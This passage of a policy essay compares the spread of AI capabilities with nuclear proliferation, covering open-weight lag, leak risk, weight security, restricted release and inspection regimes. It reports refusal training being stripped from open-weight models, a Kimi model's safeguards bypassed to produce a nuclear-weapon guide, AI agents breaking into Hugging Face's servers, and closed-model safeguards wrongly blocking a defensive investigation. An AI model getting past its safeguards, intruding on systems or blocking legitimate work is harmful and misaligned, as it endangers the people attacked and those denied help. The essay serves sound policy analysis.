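For hacking, the lag is similar or a little longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026 after testing models in the middle of that year, reports that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of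 February 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

Other estimates are close to AISI's. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. This agreement is reassuring because the organisations used different methods, though some of their tests probably overlap.

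The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) seems to rate GLM-5.2 less highly. It judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. That gap in capability is consistent with a short lag in time, because the closed models had improved so quickly. AISI says that two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. Epoch AI places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber index. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

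All these figures could be somewhat too high or too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, so Epoch's method may understate the gap. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so its method may slightly overstate the gap. AISI's results also apply only to hacking. A model that is four months behind in hacking could be much further behind in biology, or not behind at all.

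Still, AI capabilities have spread much faster than nuclear weapons did. The Soviet Union took four years to repeat the first American test, even with the help of spies, and 61 years after that test there were nine nuclear states. In AI, capabilities comparable to those of the leading models have recently become available within months to anybody with suitable hardware.

### Copies, holders and leaks

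Adding a weakly guarded site can raise the risk of nuclear theft far more than adding another warhead to an existing bunker. Similarly, suppose an AI developer has a 5 percent chance each year of leaking a model's weights. Running 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 under the same controls would leave that chance at about 5 percent. The chance would rise if the extra copies required more data centres, more outside partners or more staff with access to the weights.

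Another independent holder raises the chance of a leak more. If each of n independent holders has a 5 percent chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.95^n. The 5 percent is invented for illustration, since nobody has enough data to estimate the real figure.

| Independent holders | At least one leak in six months | In one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
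| 1 | 2.5% | 5% | 23% |
| 3 | 7% | 14% | 54% |
| 10 | 23% | 40% | 92% |

As with nuclear sites, an average may not show where the danger is. Suppose that nine holders each have a 1 percent chance of a leak in a year and the tenth has a 40 percent chance. The average is about 5 percent, but the chance of at least one leak is 45 percent. If the careless tenth holder cuts its risk to 1 percent, the chance of at least one leak falls to under 10 percent. If instead each of the nine careful holders halves its risk, that chance falls only to about 43 percent.

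The holders are also less independent than the table assumes. Several may rent computers from the same cloud company or use the same software, so a single flaw could expose all of them. This makes a year without any leak more likely than the table suggests, but several models could also leak at once.

The calculation fits AI better than it fits warheads in one respect. A second stolen bomb would double the damage a group could do, but once a model's weights have leaked, anybody can copy them, so a second leak adds almost nothing. The chance that a leak ever happens is therefore the number that matters for AI, and the formula gives that number.

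However, the five-year column matters only if nobody publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, and at present somebody usually does within about half a year. With ten holders, the invented figure gives a 23 percent chance of a leak in those six months, and a leak would bring the spread forward by a few months at most. As long as open release continues at this pace, preventing theft gives potential victims of non-state groups some time to prepare, but it cannot keep the capability rare. Security would matter much more if the developers of open-weight models fell further behind or withheld their most dangerous models.

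The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will publish a dangerous model. If ten companies could each publish a model with a certain dangerous capability, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. One release is enough to make the capability available, even if the other nine companies withhold their models. Nuclear security has the same weakness in principle, since thieves can target the country with the worst guards, but they still have to succeed in the theft.

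### After the weights are out

Police recovered most of the nuclear material known to have been stolen, and governments have removed HEU from countries that no longer wanted it. Nothing equivalent can be done once a model's weights are published. As AISI notes, a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, close accounts, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

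Some safeguards are copied along with a model's weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this training is a little like the coded lock in a warhead. But the lock is meant to keep working after a theft, while users can often remove refusal training from an open-weight model easily. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face under a search term for versions with this training removed. The models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's own tests.

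The user also doesn't need anything scarce. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models' performance within a year. The largest open-weight models need more powerful machines, but users can rent these. One full attempt at a network simulation such as AISI's would have cost roughly $85 with the closed models AISI compared. It would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

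How much this matters depends on what else an attacker needs. CBS News reports that Mindgard, an AI security company, bypassed the restrictions on an open-weight Kimi model, which then offered a guide to building a nuclear weapon. This changes the nuclear risk very little, because a group with such a guide would still need HEU or plutonium. Hacking has no such obstacle, because the computer that runs the model can also carry out the attack. Biology lies somewhere between the two, since an attacker needs materials and laboratory skill but no industry on the scale of uranium enrichment.

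AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that the same capability may help defenders. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners fix them, whereas a stock of HEU does not protect a city against someone else's bomb. In July 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards of leading closed models misclassified parts of Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked them, so the company used open-weight models instead. The same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a public letter that defenders need access to models as capable as those attackers have. They also claimed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed.

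The Hugging Face case is evidence for the companies' view, but it involved a technology company with expert staff. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, who considers the defensive argument overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A later result supports him. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Users were therefore exposed even though Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already found and fixed the flaws.

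Defenders are probably worse off in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, while a new vaccine takes months at best and people have to be persuaded to take it. The leaders' head start of four to seven months may therefore be long enough to help defend against a new hacking capability but far too short for a new biological one.

### Does access help novices do harm?

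All of this assumes that having a capable model makes someone more dangerous. It might only save time for experts and organised groups. The fear that resembles the fear of nuclear terrorism is that a model will let people do great harm that they could not have done without it.

The evidence is strongest for cybercrime. In August 2025 Anthropic described a man with little technical skill who had used its model, Claude, to write ransomware, which he sold for $400 to $1,200. The company judged that he could not have made the central parts without Claude. Another criminal, working alone, used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Both accounts come from Claude's developer, and there is no way to know what these people would have done without AI. Still, these were actual crimes, and the first man seems to have lacked the skills that Claude supplied.

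For biological weapons, researchers have to rely on experiments, and early experiments tested only planning. In a RAND exercise published in January 2024, teams that used AI models produced attack plans no more viable than those of teams with only the internet. In a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people who used a later model, Claude Opus 4, to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as a group with only the internet. But writing a good plan is much easier than doing the laboratory work, as Michael Levi argues about nuclear weapons.

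The most direct test so far is a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. About half could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

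The result offers only limited reassurance because so few people succeeded, four out of 77 in one group and five out of 76 in the other. With such small numbers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial cannot rule out that AI nearly triples a novice's chance of success. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

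The trial therefore shows that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a summer, but it does not rule out a modest benefit. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable. Unlike the participants, a terrorist group could choose members with some training, work for years and try again after failures. But it would have to obtain dangerous materials and stay hidden, which the participants did not have to do.

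No comparable trial has tested people who already have laboratory skills, although they may be the ones a model helps most. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report all involved researchers who used Claude for advanced work that could have aided weapons development. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes the company, which calls them "working scientists" and declines to assert that they intended harm. These cases suggest that someone with training and a laboratory would find a model worth using, and such a person starts much closer to a weapon than the trial's volunteers did. The cases are not evidence that AI has given novices a biological weapon, or that anyone was trying to make one.

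## 2024 to 2026: proposals to limit or prepare for the spread of AI capabilities

A dangerous capability that appears in a leading closed model is likely to reach an open-weight model within about half a year. Governments can try to lengthen this delay or make better use of it to prepare, and writers on AI policy disagree about which deserves more effort. Those who favor lengthening it draw openly on nuclear nonproliferation.

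### Chips, secrets and safeguards

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes that case most directly. Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper is best known for a separate idea, that great powers will deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Such threats do little to deter a terrorist group that has no data centres, so the three want to keep catastrophic capabilities away from such groups by controlling chips, protecting model weights and research secrets, and building safeguards into the models that people can use.

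Proposals to control AI chips are modelled on controls on weapons-usable nuclear material. Governments would license exports of advanced chips, track who holds them, and require built-in software features that could, for instance, confirm a chip's location. This could limit who trains a leading model, since the largest clusters may contain hundreds of thousands of chips, but it could not limit who runs the model afterwards. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the policy researcher Helen Toner, calls export controls useless against somebody with eight chips in a basement. Toner also told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there was very little agreement about what the existing American controls were for. Their purpose matters because a control that slows a rival state's training may do nothing about a small violent group.

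Protecting weights is more like guarding warheads. A developer limits access, checks its staff and watches for intruders. These measures can prevent theft, but they don't stop another company from training a similar model or publishing its own weights.

Research secrets are harder to guard. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a training method exists in code, documents and people's heads rather than in a single file, and that somebody can give it away in a short conversation. They mainly recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people know a complete method, as the Manhattan Project did. Strong protection against states could also require isolated buildings, restrictions on travel and remote work, and years of preparation. Rival companies and states would benefit most from stolen secrets, because a small group could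 not afford the training that the secrets improve.

Safeguards on a deployed model are meant to prevent misuse, as a coded lock does on a nuclear warhead. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check who its customers are. Outsiders often have to rely on the developer's claim that these measures work. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that xAI said its models refused almost all harmful requests even without filters, but that one of them did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. The article notes that xAI may have intended its safeguards to be narrow.

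None of the three measures affects open release unless governments also restrict what developers may publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests a middle course, in which developers would publish the weights of a more capable model only after showing that publication was safe enough, and would otherwise restrict access. But every capable developer would have to take part for this to work.

### How well developers guard their weights

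The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND (2024), whose researchers consulted 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. The descriptions below follow *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

| Level | What the system can probably stop |
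|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies and similar institutions |
| SL5 | Most of those institutions' top-priority operations, though RAND claims only that this is plausible |

RAND puts terrorists in the third class of attacker, with hackers and disgruntled employees, so a developer needs roughly security level 3 (SL3) to protect a model against direct theft by a non-state group. The higher levels also matter, because a state that steals a model becomes another holder, and its own insiders could leak the model.

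Even a system with a 95 percent chance of stopping each serious attempt has a 64 percent chance of failing at least once in 20 independent attempts.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. The developers' own statements are less definite. Google DeepMind's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines, recommends protection "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for a model that could significantly help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By RAND's definitions, that level would not reliably stop an insider or a criminal syndicate. For a model that could automate AI research, the framework recommends SL4, but only if the whole field adopts it. The company says it follows RAND's goals and principles, not the list of specific measures, which makes its security level hard for outsiders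 to check.

Anthropic's 2025 policy set a goal close to SL3. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), models above a certain level of danger had to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal their weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published similar policies, including the largest American ones. Like NTI's scores for nuclear security, these policies record rules but cannot show whether anyone follows them.

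Outside grades suggest wide differences between AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing marks to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its marks cover safety in general and are weak evidence about theft from DeepSeek and Mistral in particular, because both have published the weights of many of their models.

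Tight security disrupts an AI developer's work more than it disrupts the storage of warheads, because a warhead can sit in a vault for years while a developer's weights have to be on computers that serve customers every day. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers SL3 appropriate for the models of its time, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. It argues that real assurance would take SL5, but that a careful company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would then overtake it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements. It draws on American government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, which gives some idea of how demanding SL5 would be.

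### The case for preparing instead

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees with advocates of restriction that capable AI could make mass-casualty attacks easier, that some people would attempt them, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she disagrees that the answer is to keep the capability out of reach indefinitely.

Kembery's reason is the difference between the frontier, meaning the best models at any time, and a fixed level of capability. A government that wants to watch the frontier can concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters, because the cost of training the best model keeps rising. But the risk of terrorism depends on a fixed level of capability. A model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus stays dangerous when better models appear, and it gets cheaper to reproduce. Kembery cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level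 of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. A regulator that started by watching everybody able to spend $100 million would then have to watch everybody able to spend $100,000.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking in the same way. Inspectors would have started by monitoring enrichment plants and ended up monitoring anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would have become more intrusive and less effective.

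Kembery argues that current AI rules are based on the assumption that dangerous models need huge clusters. That need keeps the number of companies to regulate small, gives early warning of new capabilities, and provides something physical to inspect. He expects smaller models, hidden training and scattered computers to undermine all three advantages. He compares this to a situation where officials have prepared for one kind of bomb but may face another that is much easier to build.

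Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison more completely in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. In AI, chips come closest to this, but smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced ones to China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI has no equivalent of the line between civil and military nuclear programmes. Inspectors can ask whether a country has diverted reactor fuel to weapons, but the same AI model may write software for both a bank and a criminal.

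Horowitz and Kahn would rely instead on standards bodies, such as the organisation that sets rules for international aviation. That suits companies that want to trade legally, but it offers little protection against people who do not. Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a country either has a bomb or doesn't, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. This is a good point about states, but for a terrorist group, a gradual improvement could still make the difference between a failed attack and a successful one.

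Toner instead proposes treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a period for building defences. She supports modest delays to open release because they lengthen this period. Forecasting also lengthens it, because people can start work before the first dangerous model exists. If they foresee a capability a year before the first model has it, and open-weight models follow five months after that model, they have 17 months to prepare instead of five.

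She thought in 2025 that the warning had already come for models that help novices make known pathogens. The trial with mid-2025 models did not show that they helped novices do this, so defenders may have gained extra time since, though this helps only if someone has used it to work on defences.

Peter Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about relying on defence, because they think some technologies, including biological weapons, are much easier to use than to defend against. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail if new techniques suddenly made models that are already public more dangerous, or if several threats arrived at once. She still considers preparation the better bet, and suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two. If so, their disagreement with her is mostly about emphasis, although *Superintelligence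 Strategy* does seem to call for lasting controls.

### Who would hold the power

Another objection is that restriction leaves powerful AI to a few companies, or to the government that supervises them. Kembery takes the worry about companies seriously. Small and open models let more people build things for themselves, and a theory of justice that values equal opportunity seems to favour such models.

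Kembery replies that giving more people a tool is not the same as democracy, which concerns how people make decisions, and that a democratic country may vote to restrict a dangerous tool. He adds that only a small minority of people can program, so most would benefit from AI through products that others make, and that governments could also share the gains through taxes. These replies work best where voters can control the companies and officials in charge. Kembery wants to widen access wherever this would not help malicious users, and he asks researchers to measure how much each level of access adds for legitimate and malicious users.

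The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan worry more about government. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that seriously enforcing limits on the spread of AI capabilities would mean covering open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. Officials would then decide what companies could release, and perhaps what researchers could publish. They recall that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

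The encryption case shows that officials can misjudge a technology and that courts and governments can reverse a restriction. Published weights cannot be recalled, which is an argument for erring on the side of delay when the potential harm is very large. But Kapoor and Narayanan are right to ask supporters of restriction where they would stop. A rule that covers a named capability for a fixed period is much less dangerous to liberty than an open-ended power to license models.

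According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House barred the armed forces from using Claude at all after Anthropic sought, in March 2026, to restrict its use in autonomous weapons and surveillance. This makes the worry about government more concrete, because a government that can decide who receives advanced AI can use that power in disputes unrelated to terrorism. But a company that publishes a dangerous model also decides for everyone else without asking them. Barnett and Scher consider four futures. They rate the danger of a lasting authoritarian or otherwise harmful order as high if the American government races to control advanced AI itself, and as medium in the other three, which include light regulation and an international halt.

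### Restricted release

Developers have begun to restrict access to their own models. In September 2026 OpenAI started to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" on its scale for hacking capability. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. Anthropic offered one model under two levels of safeguards. Such arrangements let a developer release a model without giving every customer all of its capabilities.

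Anthropic had taken a stricter approach with Mythos Preview in April. After finding that the model could exploit flaws in major operating systems on its own, the company gave 50 organisations access to it without the weights, and they used it to find and repair flaws in their software. This is safer than the Atomic Energy Commission's old practice of leasing uranium to companies and trusting them to account for it, because a developer can cut off a customer's access at once and has nothing to recover.

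Every additional customer still adds people who might misuse the access or fail to protect it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day the company announced the limited release. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can shut the intruders out. But the group got in through somebody with legitimate access, as has also happened in nuclear thefts.

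The choice of customers also determines who is protected. When Anthropic wanted to add another 70 organisations, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power for everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such programmes important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies lack the staff to use them. An attacker can choose the weakest of these, just as a nuclear thief can choose the worst-guarded site.

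### What a delay of months is worth

A delay protects people only to the extent that they repair something before it ends. Suppose that defenders fix half of their remaining vulnerable systems every h months. After a delay of T months, the share still exposed is

0.5^(T/h)

The repair times in this table are invented for illustration.

| Time to fix half of what remains | Still exposed after 5 months | After 10 months |
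|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 0.1% |
| 6 months | 56% | 31% |
| 12 months | 75% | 56% |

A software company that updates its customers' machines automatically might belong in the top row, where five months is nearly enough and another five adds little. A hospital with old equipment and two technicians might belong in the bottom row, and would still have most of its weaknesses when the capability became public. Because the result depends only on T divided by h, doubling the speed of repairs has the same effect as doubling the delay. With a lag of about half a year, faster repair may also be easier to achieve than a longer delay, since it does not require every capable developer in the world to cooperate.

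Toner's suggestions for this period include training the operators of power and water systems, building the best models into widely used defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and planning for recovery after a large attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also propose extending payments for reporting flaws beyond technology companies to the public services that need them most. They point out that programs that find software flaws have outperformed people for years and have been free to everyone, and that defenders benefited because they knew their own systems better than attackers did. They admit that the early internet was a painful period, when teenagers could bring down major websites. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise predicts that the contest between attackers and defenders will look more like fraud prevention than nonproliferation,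 with defenders continually adapting.

Much of the defensive work in biology does not require access to a new model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and sequences, governments can track dangerous materials, and health services can stockpile protective equipment and improve their detection of outbreaks. Kapoor and Narayanan favour such measures because they work whether or not an attacker used AI. These measures also resemble nuclear security more than chip controls do, because they protect the physical things an attacker still needs after getting the knowledge. But many take years, and delaying the spread of AI capabilities by a few months would give a government time to do little more than pass a screening rule it had already drafted.

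Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience also has a political weakness. It needs money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few companies. A government that imposes a delay and then postpones the repairs gains very little, because the capability will still spread. By contrast, once HEU was removed from a reactor, the site stayed free of it even if officials lost interest.

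### An inspectorate for AI

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both pointed to the IAEA as a model for an international AI agency. Such an agency would need something to count, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register of advanced chips, records of every transfer, identity checks on buyers, and audits of how large clusters have been used. Some chips might also stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed, or be unable to connect to more than a fixed number of others. Several of these features still need research. The purpose is to stop training runs above an agreed limit, mainly because people might lose control of the resulting systems.

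Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals for closer scrutiny of training runs that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and of clusters able to perform 10^20 a second. A cluster of that speed, running at full capacity, would reach the training threshold in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. One with a hundredth of the speed would take about 116 days. These times would affect how often inspectors needed to check a cluster, just as the IAEA's significant quantity helps determine how often its inspectors must visit. Monthly visits might catch the slower cluster before it reached the threshold, but the faster one would need continuous monitoring.

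The limit would also have to fall over time. Kembery cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every 8.4 months. At that rate, a model that once required 10^25 operations would require only 10^24 after 28 months and fall outside the rule. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to lower the limit as tests show smaller training runs matching earlier results. Each reduction would bring more companies under inspection, making the rule more intrusive, as Toner predicts.

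An agency of this kind would copy the IAEA's safeguards against diversion by states, not its work on theft, where the IAEA can only advise. Counting chips would not reveal the theft of model weights, because weights can be stolen without taking any chips.

Inspectors could instead examine how a developer protects its weights and controls what data leaves its computers. RAND notes that the weights of leading models are large, which makes copying easier to detect or prevent. One terabyte takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte a second, but more than 11 days at a megabyte a second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking a model's outputs so that a thief cannot easily hide pieces of the weights among them. This is meant to make a secret theft take days or even years instead of minutes or hours, which would give guards time to notice.

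Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the ability to monitor and halt dangerous AI work everywhere. They also point out a difficulty with plans that rely on states deterring one another through sabotage, such as the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Security must be strong enough to keep non-state groups out but weak enough for rival states to see what a developer is doing, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. A foreign agency that can break in to observe may also be able to copy the model, and its own security would then matter as much as the developer's. Agreed inspections could let states observe one another's work without break-ins, if they trusted the inspectors with access to their most valuable models.
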